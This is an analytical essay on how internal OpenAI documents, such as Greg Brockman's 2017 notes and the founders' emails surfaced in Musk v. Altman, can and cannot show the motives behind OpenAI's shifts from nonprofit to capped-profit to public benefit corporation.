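# Using internal documents from AI companies as evidence of their governance motives

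## How internal documents become public and which decisions they are used to explain

Internal documents are the emails, messages, notes, memos and minutes that people write for use within an organisation or for themselves. Many from AI companies have become public in recent years, especially from OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. Lawyers, journalists and campaigners use them to explain why those companies chose their governance structures. A governance structure is a company's legal form and its rules on who controls it, who profits from it and who can remove its leaders. OpenAI has had three since 2015: a nonprofit, a "capped-profit" company under a nonprofit, and a public benefit corporation under a foundation. Its leaders publicly gave a reason for each.

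Some internal documents point to reasons other than those a company gave publicly. In the announcement *OpenAI LP*, OpenAI (2019) said it would take investors' money because it needed billions of dollars for computing power and staff. In late 2017, co-founder Greg Brockman had written in his private notes that "it would be nice to be making the billions". The note might show that the public reason was false, that it was true but incomplete, or only that Brockman was thinking about money when he wrote it.

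Most of the record is in the words of four OpenAI founders: Brockman, Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Ilya Sutskever. Brockman was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time, and Sutskever was its chief scientist. Musk, the chief executive of Tesla, gave OpenAI about $38 million in its early years and co-chaired it with Altman, who later became OpenAI's chief executive. Shivon Zilis, who worked for Musk and is the mother of four of his children, served on OpenAI's board and carried messages between him and the other founders. Microsoft has been OpenAI's largest outside investor and main supplier of computing since 2019.

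Arguments about internal documents often confuse motives, justifications and effects. A motive is the reason people made a choice, a justification is the reason they gave to others, and an effect is what followed, whether or not anyone wanted it. When Musk resigned from OpenAI's board in February 2018, the justification, as Fortune (2019) reported it, was that Tesla's growing interest in AI gave him a conflict of interest. An email he had sent the other founders three weeks earlier is evidence of a different motive. He told them that OpenAI was on "a path of certain failure relative to Google" and that he would cut his involvement to near zero unless they fixed things. The effect was financial. OpenAI went looking for investors, although Musk kept paying the rent for its offices. The conflict of interest may still have been real, since Musk's email also named a major expansion of Tesla's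 AI work as one of two ways forward.

The effects of a decision are easy to document and to misuse as evidence of its motive. Ortutay (2026), in *Federal court rejects Elon Musk's claims against OpenAI*, reported that Brockman disclosed at a trial in 2026 that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. The stake would be worth the same if he had wanted a for-profit company only to pay for computers.

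### How the papers get out, and who chooses them

Papers leave a company by four routes, and different people do the choosing on each.

Litigation is the richest source of internal documents from OpenAI. During discovery, a stage of US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant documents and answer questions under oath. Much of this material stays confidential until a judge unseals it. Musk sued Altman, Brockman, OpenAI and Microsoft over OpenAI's move away from the nonprofit form, and discovery in that case produced Brockman's notes. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers quoted them at length in her January 2026 order in *Musk v. Altman*, which sent the main claims to trial. The case failed in May 2026 because Musk had filed too late.

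The great advantage of discovery is that a company cannot lawfully withhold a relevant document just because it is embarrassing. But people still select the material at every step. One side's lawyers decide what to request, and the other side's lawyers search the files and decide which documents fit the request. Each side attaches to its filings the pages that help it. Brockman's notes reached the judge as exhibits to a lawyer's declaration, and the judge quoted only some passages, leaving out text between them.

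Press coverage can also change how a document reads. In the order, one line of the notes begins "cannot say that we are committed to the non-profit", with no subject. *Musk vs. Altman* (Roytburg, 2026), a Fortune article, adds a bracketed "He" at the start. The line was most likely about Brockman and his colleagues, but the addition makes it about somebody else.

In a leak, someone inside the company copies a document and passes it out without permission. The leaker chooses what to pass on, and an editor then chooses what to publish from it. Leakers usually have a worry or a grievance, and few of them pass on papers that show a board doing its job, so leaked documents are likely to look worse than the files they came from. Companies also disclose information themselves when they expect it to leak. In June 2026 OpenAI announced that it had filed confidential paperwork to sell shares on the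 stock market. O'Brien (2026), in *OpenAI files confidential SEC paperwork for IPO*, quotes the company's explanation: "We expect it to leak so we're just announcing it".

Sometimes a journalist sees a document, or hears someone read from it, and publishes only a few quotations or a paraphrase. Much of what the public first learned about the memos behind the board's dismissal of Altman in 2023 came this way. The source chooses what to show, the reporter chooses what to print, and nobody else can check the surrounding text. Readers have to trust both the reporter and the source, who is often anonymous.

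Finally, a company can publish its own internal documents. *Elon Musk wanted an OpenAI for-profit* (OpenAI, 2024) is a web page of emails and text messages that OpenAI posted in December 2024, while Musk's suit was under way. OpenAI selected, redacted and ordered the messages, and wrote the headings. In one heading, OpenAI wrote that Musk warned in January 2018 that OpenAI would certainly fail "unless we merged into Tesla". In the email underneath, which is milder, Musk named two paths, a major expansion of OpenAI and a major expansion of Tesla's AI work, and said both might happen at once. Musk did propose attaching OpenAI to Tesla, but Gonzalez Rogers quotes him on this from a different exhibit.

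Self-published papers still have some value as evidence. Musk had been a party to most of the emails and could have exposed a forgery or a dishonest cut within hours. OpenAI also published passages that weaken its own case. Its commentary accurately quotes a long email of January 2018 in which Brockman told Musk that "our goal and mission are fundamentally correct". Later in the same email, Brockman wrote that OpenAI must try its best to remain a nonprofit. Gonzalez Rogers quoted that line, also accurately, in her order as one of the assurances that Musk received.

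### The decisions in dispute

OpenAI began in December 2015 as a nonprofit, a corporation that has no owners and may not distribute its profits to shareholders. *OpenAI Announced* (Conn, 2015) reprinted the founders' press release, which said they chose this form so that the lab could work "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". The founding papers that Gonzalez Rogers cites add that OpenAI would not exist for anyone's private gain and would seek to open-source its technology for the public benefit. Musk already had doubts about the form in November 2015, when he wrote to Altman that an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it would probably be better.

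By 2017 OpenAI's founders had concluded that donations would not cover the cost of building artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. That July, Sutskever wrote to Musk and Brockman that OpenAI should go from 600 specialised processors to 5,000 as soon as possible. He thought the hardware for AGI might eventually cost up to $10 billion.

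Talks about a for-profit company followed. Musk had one registered in September 2017 as a public benefit corporation (PBC), a for-profit company whose charter names a public purpose that its directors must weigh alongside shareholders' interests. Brockman's notes use "b-corp" for the same idea. The talks broke down on September 20, after Brockman and Sutskever objected to how much control Musk would have. Musk replied that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others firmly committed to staying, and that otherwise they could "go do something on your own". Altman wrote back that he remained enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure.

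The date of that reply is uncertain. Gonzalez Rogers dates it to the following day. OpenAI's web page gives it the same date and minute as two emails from Musk, which looks like a copying error. The date matters a little because it affects whether Altman had a night to think before giving his reassurance.

Musk left OpenAI's board on February 20, 2018. On March 11, 2019, OpenAI announced its capped-profit company, OpenAI LP. It was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and the limited partners share in its profits without running it. The nonprofit was the general partner, and investors and employees were the limited partners. OpenAI capped its first investors' returns at 100 times their investment, and anything above the cap was to go to the nonprofit. Under the announced rules, only board members without a financial stake could vote on decisions where the interests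 of investors and the mission might conflict. OpenAI then moved all its employees and, in the words of its own witness, "substantially all" of its intellectual property from the nonprofit to the new company.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in July 2019, and by the end of 2024 it had put in $13.75 billion over four rounds. The first agreement made Microsoft the only cloud computing supplier for both the nonprofit and the partnership.

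The nonprofit's board kept the power to remove the chief executive and used it to remove Altman in November 2023, but he returned within days. According to Ortutay, former directors Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley were among several witnesses at the 2026 trial who described concerns about his truthfulness.

Plans to weaken the nonprofit's control predated the dismissal. In February 2022, Altman shared with Microsoft a proposal for a new structure that aimed in part to take the nonprofit out of "formal control". In 2024, it became public that OpenAI planned to become a public benefit corporation. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) reports that the original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business, and that Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, opened a review in October 2024. After she and California's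 attorney general, Rob Bonta, pressed the company, OpenAI changed the plan and left the nonprofit in charge.

On October 28, 2025, OpenAI's nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business below it became OpenAI Group PBC. The Foundation appoints the Group's directors and can replace them at any time. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, the Foundation held 26% of the shares at closing, worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest. The caps on profit are gone, and every shareholder now owns ordinary stock that rises with the value of the company. Bret Taylor, who chairs the board, defended the change in *Built to benefit everyone* (2025), writing that the more OpenAI succeeds as a company, the more money its nonprofit will have for philanthropy.

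Internal documents cover some of these decisions much better than others. The record of the 2017 talks includes emails, text messages and private notes, some written within hours of a meeting, while the record of the 2025 restructuring is mostly press releases and the conditions that the two attorneys general obtained.

### Who needs to know the motive

Donors need internal documents because the law gives them few other options. Sam Brunson, a professor of nonprofit law whom Roytburg interviewed, explained that a person who gives to a charity and later dislikes its direction can generally do no more than stop giving. The exception is fraud, which requires showing that the charity lied when it took the money, not just that it later changed its plans. A case can therefore depend on what the founders intended on the day of a donation, and a private note from that week may be the best evidence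 of their intent.

Regulators have a different reason to examine internal documents. Under Delaware law, the attorney general acts for a nonprofit's beneficiaries, and OpenAI's mission names all of humanity. Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, obtained a condition that directors of the PBC consider only the mission, and no financial interest, when they decide on safety and security. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025) lists concessions meant to keep charitable assets in use for their intended purpose. Outsiders can check whether a safety committee exists, but internal documents are one of the few ways to learn whether financial interests influenced a director's decision.

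Employees accepted OpenAI's stated mission as part of the terms of their employment. Brockman told Musk in January 2018 that OpenAI lost recruits "pretty much only on comp" (pay), so many who joined had probably turned down higher pay elsewhere. From 2019, everyone who received a stake signed an agreement that the company's duty to its charter came first, even at the expense of that stake. If the leaders were not sincere about the mission, employees made these concessions for nothing.

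For everybody else, the question is mainly what OpenAI will do next. The company reserved the right in 2019 to update its structure "as the world changes", and it has since done so. The present structure also leaves a lot to the judgement of a few people. *OpenAI Report Card*, a campaign publication that appeared a year after the 2025 deal, points out that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors also sit on the board of the company they are supposed to oversee. The appointment of Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, in September 2026 raised the number who sit only on the Foundation's board from one to two.

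A sale of shares to the public would add many owners with an interest in returns. Bracy (2026), in *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*, has urged the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, to look into a special Class N share. This share lets the Foundation control the company's board even if it sells its entire 26% stake. Whether the share protects the mission depends on the goals of the people who vote it.

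Readers of the OpenAI papers hold three main views of what such documents can show. Some think people are most candid when they write for themselves or close colleagues, so private writings reveal the real motives behind a public story. Others say the damning lines come from a much longer record, which as a whole shows that the founders needed money for computing and fell out over who would be in control. A third group gives little weight to anyone's words, private or public, and infers motives from the leaders' decisions and the legal terms they signed.

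## The view that private writings show the real motives

People who hold this view trust a private note more than an announcement or later testimony because someone who writes a note on the evening of a meeting has nobody to persuade. A company drafts an announcement for investors, recruits and regulators, and has time to settle on a reason that sounds good. A witness who testifies years later has lawyers' advice and a stake in the result. The writer of the note also doesn't know yet how things will turn out, so he can't adjust his reasons to fit the outcome. If the note makes him look bad, readers have another reason to believe it, since people seldom invent their own faults.

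Brockman's notes, written in 2017, fit this description better than most corporate papers. At the trial in May 2026, according to AIChief's *How Elon Musk left OpenAI, according to Greg Brockman*, he called them "deeply personal writings" that he had never meant the world to see, and said he was not ashamed of anything in them. By then he had a fortune in OpenAI shares, and Musk was asking the court to remove him from his job. That is an obvious reason to prefer what he wrote in 2017 to how he explained it in 2026.

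Musk's lawyers built much of their case on the preference for private writings. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) reprints parts of one filing, in which they wrote that Musk's co-founders "secretly had other plans" and that Brockman "admitted" as much in his "private diary". Much of their argument is already in that wording. In her January 2026 order, available as FindLaw's *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, Gonzalez Rogers called the same pages "personal files" and noted that "diary" was Musk's term. Parts of the pages are closer to minutes, with each speaker named.

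Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026) quotes Marc Toberoff, one of Musk's lawyers, who said after the order that OpenAI's leaders had made "knowingly false assurances" and had put "personal self-enrichment" first. In his closing argument, Steven Molo, Musk's lead trial lawyer, likewise said that the executives had pursued personal gain through stock grants and through deals with companies in which they held stakes, according to Axios' *Musk lawyers accuse OpenAI of deception in close of mega-trial* (2026).

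Several journalists with no stake in the case also gave the notes great weight. Roytburg called them the most damaging single piece of evidence that Musk's co-founders had lied to him. Lopatto, in *OpenAI co-founder Greg Brockman testifies in Musk v. Altman trial*, treated the journal as the strongest evidence in Musk's case up to that point. A report by The Next Web argued that both sides' private writings made their reasons for fighting in public "uncomfortably clear". Bloomberg Law's *Musk v. Altman Comes Down to Credibility* (2026), however, found no "smoking-gun document" after two weeks of testimony and suggested that the case depended on whom the jurors believed.

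### The papers in date order

The sequence began at 2:08 p.m. on September 20, 2017, near the end of the talks about a for-profit company, when Sutskever sent Musk and Altman a long message on behalf of himself and Brockman. The time comes from *OpenAI Email Archives from Musk v. Altman*, a collection posted on the forum LessWrong. Most of the message concerned Musk's control, but the two men also admitted that they had let "the idea of financial return 2-3 years down the line" drive their decisions, and that they had not spoken their "full truth" in the negotiation.

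Nine minutes later, Musk threatened to stop funding them. He wrote that they could "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit" if they did not want to leave. Gonzalez Rogers quotes this reply in her order without the message that provoked it. At 3:08 Musk added that he was not pressing them to accept the terms they had been discussing, which were "no longer on the table".

The assurances came over the next two days. Altman wrote at 9:17 the following morning that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!" That timestamp matches the judge's dating, so he probably had a night to think about it.

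Brockman's assurance reached Musk through Shivon Zilis. On September 22, she told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever "would like to continue with the non-profit structure" and knew they would have to guarantee that they wouldn't go off and do something else. That evening she reported that Altman was "great with keeping non-profit". Gonzalez Rogers describes Brockman as assuring Musk "via email to Shivon Zilis", but in the email archive the message is from Zilis to Musk, and the wording is her summary of a conversation.

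Gonzalez Rogers next considers the line that Musk's lawyers used most, Brockman's "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Just before it, Brockman had written that this was "the only chance we have to get out from Elon" and asked whether Musk was the "glorious leader" he would pick. He then wrote that accepting Musk's terms would destroy "our ability to choose" and "the economics".

She dates the entry only to September 2017, but the exact day matters. Atkins (2026), in *'What Will Take Me To $1B?'*, places it days after Brockman told Musk that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, which would mean Brockman was privately contradicting an assurance he had just given. The wording suggests an earlier date, though, because Brockman was still deciding whether to accept Musk's "terms". Musk had been asking for 50% to 60% of the shares, and he withdrew his terms on the afternoon of September 20. Brockman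 therefore most likely wrote the entry before then, and so before he had assured Musk of anything. AIChief also dates the line to the period of the talks. But "terms" could instead mean the guarantee that Zilis mentioned on September 22, in which case Atkins would be right.

The November 6 entry contains the passages that did OpenAI the most harm. After talking with Sutskever, Brockman wrote, "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". He said they could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He added that the "true answer" was that they wanted Musk out. He couldn't see them converting to a for-profit without "a very nasty fight", in which Musk's story would "correctly be that we weren't honest with him in the end". He explained that they hadn't been honest about still wanting the for-profit, "just without him".

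Near the end of the same entry, Brockman wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him, and called that "pretty morally bankrupt". He also recorded that he and Sutskever had told Musk they wanted to get more results in the nonprofit and raise money there.

The remark about how nice it would be to be "making the billions" appeared a few days later under the heading "our plan", along with the thought that "maybe we should flip to a for profit". In January 2018, Brockman assured Musk that OpenAI would try to stay a nonprofit, and his reason was that "the moral high ground" was its "biggest tool". It is strange to call a principle a tool, though the word is natural in an email about strategy.

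The last paper comes from Microsoft rather than OpenAI. In March 2018, a few weeks after Musk left the board, Altman told Microsoft about plans for a commercial venture selling hardware and services for training AI. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, passed the plans around. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, replied, "I wonder if the big OpenAI donors are aware of these plans?" Scott could not imagine that they had funded an open effort to gather talent so that OpenAI could build "a closed, for profit thing on its back".

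Scott's email is good evidence of how the plans looked to a well-informed outsider who had no part in the founders' quarrel, but poor evidence of why the founders made them, since he was guessing at the donors' intentions and did not discuss the founders' own. Gonzalez Rogers used it to decide a separate matter, whether Microsoft might have known that OpenAI was breaking a duty to its donors. Part of the answer to Scott's question is that Altman sent Musk draft terms for the company that became OpenAI LP on August 31, 2018, and Musk did not respond.

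### From the papers to a hidden motive

Musk's lawyers reason roughly as follows:

- OpenAI's leaders assured Musk that they wanted to keep the nonprofit.
- In private they wanted a for-profit company.
- They later created one.
- So the assurances were a cover, and what they covered was a wish to get rich.

The emails show that Altman gave an assurance and Zilis relayed others, but nobody in them promised to keep the nonprofit for any length of time. Altman described his enthusiasm, and Zilis described what Brockman and Sutskever would like. Yuan (2026) reports in *Personal diary of OpenAI’s Brockman revealed to US jury in Musk lawsuit* that Brockman testified he had never committed to Musk to keep OpenAI a nonprofit, and the wording of the emails is consistent with that. Brunson told Roytburg that Musk would need an explicit promise never to create a for-profit subsidiary, and doubted that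 one existed. Even so, Musk had asked for a commitment in exchange for his money, and the founders could expect him to take warm words as a kind of answer.

The private preference is also well documented for two of the founders, Brockman and Sutskever. Brockman wrote "we" after a conversation with Sutskever, and by "still wanting" a for-profit he implied that the wish had not lapsed since the talks broke down. The word "still" helps Musk's case considerably because it connects a note from November with assurances from September. There is no equivalent evidence for Altman, since the notes are Brockman's and Gonzalez Rogers quotes nothing that Altman wrote for himself. When Toberoff speaks of what "OpenAI's leadership" knew to be false, he attributes to a group what one man's notes show.

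OpenAI created a for-profit company, controlled by the nonprofit, in March 2019. This was sixteen months after the November entry, well past the three months in Brockman's sentence, and Musk had already left. To show that the private preference caused the conversion, Musk's lawyers would have to show that founders who sincerely preferred a nonprofit would have acted differently in 2019. Brockman's notes don't help show this, because he wrote them before anyone knew how much money the nonprofit could raise.

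The conclusion claims that the founders hid something and that what they hid was greed. The first claim is better supported. Musk knew that his co-founders had wanted a for-profit company, since he had spent the summer negotiating one with them, and Brockman and Sutskever had told him in writing that financial return was driving them. But Brockman thought Musk did not know that they still wanted the company after the talks had failed, and wanted it without him. OpenAI now maintains that this preference was no secret and that the founders shared their thinking with Musk and his staff. Brockman, however, wrote at the time that Musk would "correctly" call them dishonest. The argument from candour works here, and the note deserves more weight than a statement OpenAI issued more than eight years later, during a lawsuit.

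The best evidence of concealment by Altman is an ordinary email from March 2019, in which he told Musk that OpenAI had set up its new company so that investors were clear "they should never expect a profit". OpenAI's witness later put the total cap on those profits at "north of $250 billion". Gonzalez Rogers found no evidence that Altman had told Musk the details of the cap. Musk could easily have taken the email to mean that the potential profits were small, although expecting nothing may be wise for investors in a risky venture.

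The claim about greed depends on two lines. In the first, Brockman plainly meant his own wealth, since he wrote "me". In the second, "making the billions" could refer to the founders' fortunes or to the income of an organisation that expected to need billions for computers. Brockman wrote more about control than about money. He put the loss of their "ability to choose" ahead of "the economics", and the answer he labelled "true" was that they wanted Musk out. A reader who takes the notes at face value should conclude that Brockman wanted Musk gone at least as much as he wanted wealth.

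At the trial, Molo tried to strengthen the case for greed by pointing to Brockman's later wealth. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s Lawyer Pushes OpenAI’s Brockman to Give Back $29 Billion* (2026) describes him comparing the $1 billion line with Brockman's present stake and asking why Brockman had not given most of that stake to the nonprofit. Brockman answered that the nonprofit now held more than $150 billion in OpenAI equity. Neither figure is much evidence of his motives in 2017. His failure to donate the $100,000 he had pledged to OpenAI in emails is more useful. It is some evidence of how much the charity meant to him, though people fail to keep pledges for many reasons.

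Gonzalez Rogers wrote only that the notes "could be read to suggest" that Brockman meant to deceive Musk, and at that stage the law required her to read the evidence in Musk's favour. In making this point, she shortened the November passage to say that Brockman could not say he was committed because that would be "a lie", leaving out the condition about three months that she had quoted in full some pages earlier. The Next Web went further with its headline, *Brockman’s diary called it a lie. Now a jury will hear it*, which turned a conditional sentence into a flat accusation. According to the same report, Musk dropped his fraud claims on the Friday before jury selection, so the jurors never had to decide whether Brockman had set out to deceive him.

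The condition changes the meaning, because Brockman wrote that they could *not* say they were committed when the statement might turn out to be false. On its own, the passage shows him deciding not to lie. The surrounding text, as OpenAI later published it, includes a draft of what they might truthfully say instead. The line about not having been honest is better evidence for Musk and would have made a fairer headline.

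### Is private writing candid?

People use diaries to complain, to rehearse arguments and to try out ideas that they later drop. California Insider's *Closing Arguments in High-Stakes OpenAI Trial Focus on Reputation, Character* reports that Brockman testified that the entries were expressions of frustration. He also testified that he had been trying to work out whether he would be satisfied with his working life. He had a strong motive to say this in 2026. But the $1 billion line is a question, and a person can ask himself what would make him rich without letting the answer determine what he does.

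Musk's messages from the same weeks are a useful check because we can compare what he wrote privately with what he did next. Just after midnight on August 28, 2017, Zilis sent him a list of the others' worries about his terms. He replied within minutes that she should encourage them to go and start a company, adding "I've had enough". Sixteen days later he told Sutskever that he had "a really good feeling about this". A week after that, he had had enough again. A historian who had only the August message would conclude that Musk gave up on the talks more than three weeks before he did. Brockman's notes come from the same quarrel, and some of them may record only how he felt on a bad evening.

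Messages between colleagues need more caution than a diary, because their writers want something from the reader. In their email of September 20, Brockman and Sutskever admitted that they had withheld their concerns because they feared Musk and Altman would think less of them or walk away. By their own account, some of the private messages they had sent Musk earlier in the talks were not candid.

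The same email raises a harder problem, because the two men wrote that they had "realized" that financial return was driving their decisions, which implies that they had not seen this at the time. If so, an honest diary from early September might have been wrong about their motives. Privacy removes one reason for misleading other people, but it does not keep a writer from misreading his own motives. Someone in the middle of a fight over control and shares is not well placed to judge which of the two he cares about more.

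Executives also know that a court can order them to hand over their email, which is often given as a reason to distrust it. Someone who writes with a future lawsuit in mind will make himself look better, which weakens reassuring messages as evidence, such as Altman's cheerful sentence about the nonprofit, but has little effect on embarrassing ones. If Scott had been thinking about lawyers when he wrote about OpenAI's donors, he would surely have put it more gently or phoned instead.

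Two reasons for trusting Brockman's notes, that they were private and that they later hurt him, are in some tension. An admission is usually persuasive because the speaker risks harm when others hear it. A man who expects no readers sees no such risk, so the more private the notes were, the less it matters that they later hurt him. The November lines about dishonesty and moral bankruptcy are still more credible for being unflattering, since most people would rather not think such things about themselves. The line about $1 billion does not gain credibility in this way, because Brockman had no reason to be embarrassed in private about wanting to be rich.

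A reader who trusts the parts of Brockman's notes that hurt him needs evidence from outside the notes to dismiss the parts that help him. In the entry where he admitted to not being honest, he also judged that converting without Musk would be wrong. Musk's lawyers quoted that sentence as though it described a plan, but Brockman was giving a reason against one. He was wavering, though, and within days he was again considering a flip to a for-profit.

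The best reply to these doubts is that the entries agree with one another, while people who are merely venting tend to contradict themselves more. A single line might only reflect a mood, but Brockman wrote about getting out from under Musk in September, about wanting him out in November, and about the for-profit company again a few days later. Sutskever, who had his own view of events, signed the email about financial return.

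The agreement supports some claims more than others. The notes were all written by one man over about ten weeks, so they don't independently confirm one another, and Musk's lawyers chose entries that pointed the same way. Still, the preference for a for-profit company and the wish to be free of Musk appear so often and so plainly that it would be unreasonable to attribute them to a passing mood. There is less evidence of a desire for wealth: one line that is clearly about Brockman's own money, one that may not be, and an email in which he and Sutskever admitted to the motive and called it wrong. The desire was probably real, but nothing in these papers shows that it was strong enough to decide what OpenAI became.

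## The view that the full record shows a need for money and a dispute over control

OpenAI replies that Musk's lawyers picked a few lines out of years of emails and notes, and that the full record, read in order, supports a simpler account. In that account, the founders realized they needed far more money than donors would give. All four, including Musk, decided to set up a company that could take investment, then fell out over who would run it. On this reading, Brockman's unflattering lines are genuine, but he wrote them during a quarrel with Musk, OpenAI's main donor, and they are mostly about how to raise the money without giving Musk control.

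### Billions for computing, and who would be in charge

The emails from the summer of 2017 are good evidence of the need for money, partly because Sutskever wasn't arguing about legal forms when he wrote the first of them. On June 12 he sent Musk a progress report on an AI learning to play the video game Dota 2, and OpenAI published the email in December 2024. He wrote that a lab now needed a computer cluster 10 to 100 times larger than before to be competitive, and that OpenAI needed ten times as many graphics processors within a month or two. Musk replied the next day that they should find the cheapest way to make sure computing power was "not a constraint".

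OpenAI's funding needs soon exceeded what donors were giving. In his notes of November 6, Brockman estimated that OpenAI could need up to $150 million for 2018. In a motion asking the judge to decide the case without a trial, OpenAI (2025) reported charitable income of about $133 million for all of 2016 to 2020. In January 2018, Brockman told Musk that the people he had approached had an "appetite for donations" but a "very large appetite for investments".

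In the November notes, Brockman wrote that "right now more dollars wouldn't make us move faster", which is some evidence against a need for money. He was drafting something to say to Musk, so it may have been a negotiating position. But if it was true, a lack of money was not yet slowing the work, and the founders were worried about a shortage they expected later.

Musk clearly agreed to a for-profit company. On July 13, 2017, Brockman texted Zilis that Musk thought the nonprofit had been right early on but "may not be the right one now". A week later Musk forwarded an article about China's AI plans and called it "maybe another reason to change course". Brockman replied with a plan for OpenAI to be a nonprofit until the end of 2017, a for-profit research and hardware company from 2018, and a government project at some later date. When OpenAI's program beat top Dota players on August 11, Musk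 wrote that it was time for "the next step" and called the win "the triggering event".

Musk then had Jared Birchall, who manages his wealth, register a public benefit corporation called Open Artificial Intelligence Technologies, Inc., on September 15. The registration is the best single document on OpenAI's side, because it shows that Musk was preparing a for-profit OpenAI without relying on interpretations of his mood or on Brockman's memory. According to techyes' *Live updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's court battle*, Musk testified at the trial that he was "not averse to a small for-profit" that funded the nonprofit, as long as the tail didn't wag the dog. The company he discussed in 2017 doesn't sound small, since he wanted more than half of the shares and imagined a board of sixteen if it ended up "deciding the fate of the world".

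The founders disagreed mainly about control, because the terms in Musk's email of September 13 would have given him a majority of the board. His investment would let him appoint four directors, and the other three founders would fill three seats. He wrote that he would "unequivocally have initial control of the company, but this will change quickly", because the board would grow until he had about a quarter of the influence. But nobody could join the board unless all but one of the existing directors agreed, so with four seats Musk could have blocked every newcomer and kept his majority for as long as he liked. Nothing in the emails shows that he meant to, though the only protection against it was his word.

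Brockman and Sutskever made much the same objection a week later. They wrote that the structure gave Musk a path to "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", whatever he intended at the time, and noted that he insisted on being chief executive even though he said he hated the job. The founders had started OpenAI partly because they feared that Demis Hassabis, who runs Google's DeepMind, might end up with such power, so it would have been odd to give it to Musk instead. PC Gamer's *I read every document in the Musk vs Altman case* describes almost everyone involved as "obsessed" with Hassabis.

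The next proposal involved Tesla. In the web page *OpenAI and Elon Musk*, OpenAI (2024) quotes an email that Musk forwarded in early February 2018, which suggested that OpenAI "attach to Tesla as its cash cow". Musk added that this was "exactly right" and that no other path could hope to match Google. Gonzalez Rogers attributes the "cash cow" phrase to Musk and places it among the discussions of 2017. Musk did endorse the idea, but someone else wrote the phrase. In December 2018, ten months after leaving the board, he wrote to the others that OpenAI needed "billions per year immediately or forget it".

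This is a strong case that the founders had an ordinary reason to want investors, one that even people with no interest in getting rich would have had. It doesn't rule out that these founders also wanted to get rich, since a lab can need billions of dollars while the people who run it hope to make money for themselves.

### The September call

Musk's lawyers wrote in their filing that he had insisted OpenAI remain "essentially [a] philanthropic endeavor". The quote comes from notes of a September 2017 call between Musk, Brockman and Sutskever, and OpenAI published a longer extract in January 2026. In it, Musk says they have to work out how to "transition from non-profit" to something that is essentially philanthropic and is also a B-corp or a C-corp (an ordinary company). He wants this done quickly and says he will look into B-corps the next day.

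In context, Musk was describing what OpenAI should become, so the lawyers' word "remain" reverses his meaning. The lawyers didn't hide the subject altogether, since the previous sentence of the filing mentions that the founders discussed a for-profit arm. But a reader would think that the others raised the idea and Musk resisted it.

The notes still offer some support for Musk's case. He said that keeping the "moral high ground" was "absolutely vital" and that the nonprofit should continue in some form. A donor could say this, want a for-profit company, and still object years later to the one that was created.

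OpenAI's commentary also overstates what the call shows. It credits Sutskever rather than Musk with suggesting that the company be tied to the mission, although Musk had asked for something philanthropic before Sutskever spoke. It then describes what Musk agreed to as the "exact structure OpenAI has today", in which a foundation appoints the company's directors and owns about a quarter of the shares. Nobody on the call proposed that the nonprofit control the company or own part of it. Sutskever mentioned keeping the nonprofit beside a C-corp but said he found this less appealing than a new entity bound to the mission.

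Gonzalez Rogers shortened the passage further in her order, writing that Musk "insisted throughout those discussions" that OpenAI remain a "philanthropic endeavor". She dropped "essentially", kept the lawyers' "remain", and presented a remark from one call as a demand he made throughout. In the same paragraph, she wrote that the other three founders seemed to favour a for-profit affiliate while Musk proposed Tesla, but she didn't mention the company Musk had registered. She had to read the evidence in Musk's favour at that stage, so her summary is a poor guide to what he wanted in 2017.

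### The rest of the November 6 entry

Musk's lawyers introduced their quotations from this entry by saying his co-founders "secretly had other plans". The longer text that OpenAI published begins with a conversation among Altman, Brockman and Sutskever about whether they could accept Musk building a rival AI group inside Tesla. Sutskever says his preferences are "not set in stone", that he has "some pref for b-corp", and that he could be happy in the nonprofit. Altman says he would like Musk to stay and doesn't want a war.

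Sutskever said he could go either way. He then had breakfast with Brockman, who recorded a firmer view as one they shared, writing "conclusion is we truly want the b-corp". OpenAI's commentary presents Sutskever's flexibility as context that softens this line, and it does soften it a little. But because the breakfast came later, a reader could fairly conclude that it hardened Sutskever's preference, or that Brockman attributed his own preference to both of them.

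Later in the entry, Brockman ranked a B-corp "w/ appropriate control structure" first, a nonprofit with plenty of funding second, and quitting to start something of their own third. He also wrote that they would have preferred the B-corp but preferred the nonprofit to Tesla. The ranking suggests that the claim that they "secretly had other plans" is wrong, since people with a plan don't usually rank what they would settle for, but it still shows that they preferred a B-corp.

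According to OpenAI, Zilis told Brockman and Sutskever in early October that Musk wanted them to "commit" to the nonprofit by giving him two more board seats, promising not to quit for a time, and agreeing not to recruit colleagues away. OpenAI thinks Musk might have resumed his funding if they had accepted. So when Brockman wrote that they could not say they were "committed", he was refusing to make a promise that might have brought in money.

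OpenAI gave this account of the demand during the lawsuit, but other documents fit it. Musk had asked for "a firm commitment to stay" on September 20, and in November Brockman followed the disputed line with "statement must be" and then a list of concerns about fundraising. He was plainly working out what to tell Musk. The fit is imperfect, because Musk's terms were mostly about people staying, while Brockman was worried about the legal form. Even so, this reading explains the disputed line better than the one Musk's lawyers offered, that Brockman fretted about "concealing their plans".

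The longer extract may also change the meaning of the line about not being honest with Musk. It comes after the draft statement and a conversation with Zilis, and before an account of a meeting with Musk. If Brockman wrote about events in the order they happened, he wrote the line before the meeting and was predicting what Musk could fairly say if they kept quiet and converted later. That would be less damaging than admitting something they had already done.

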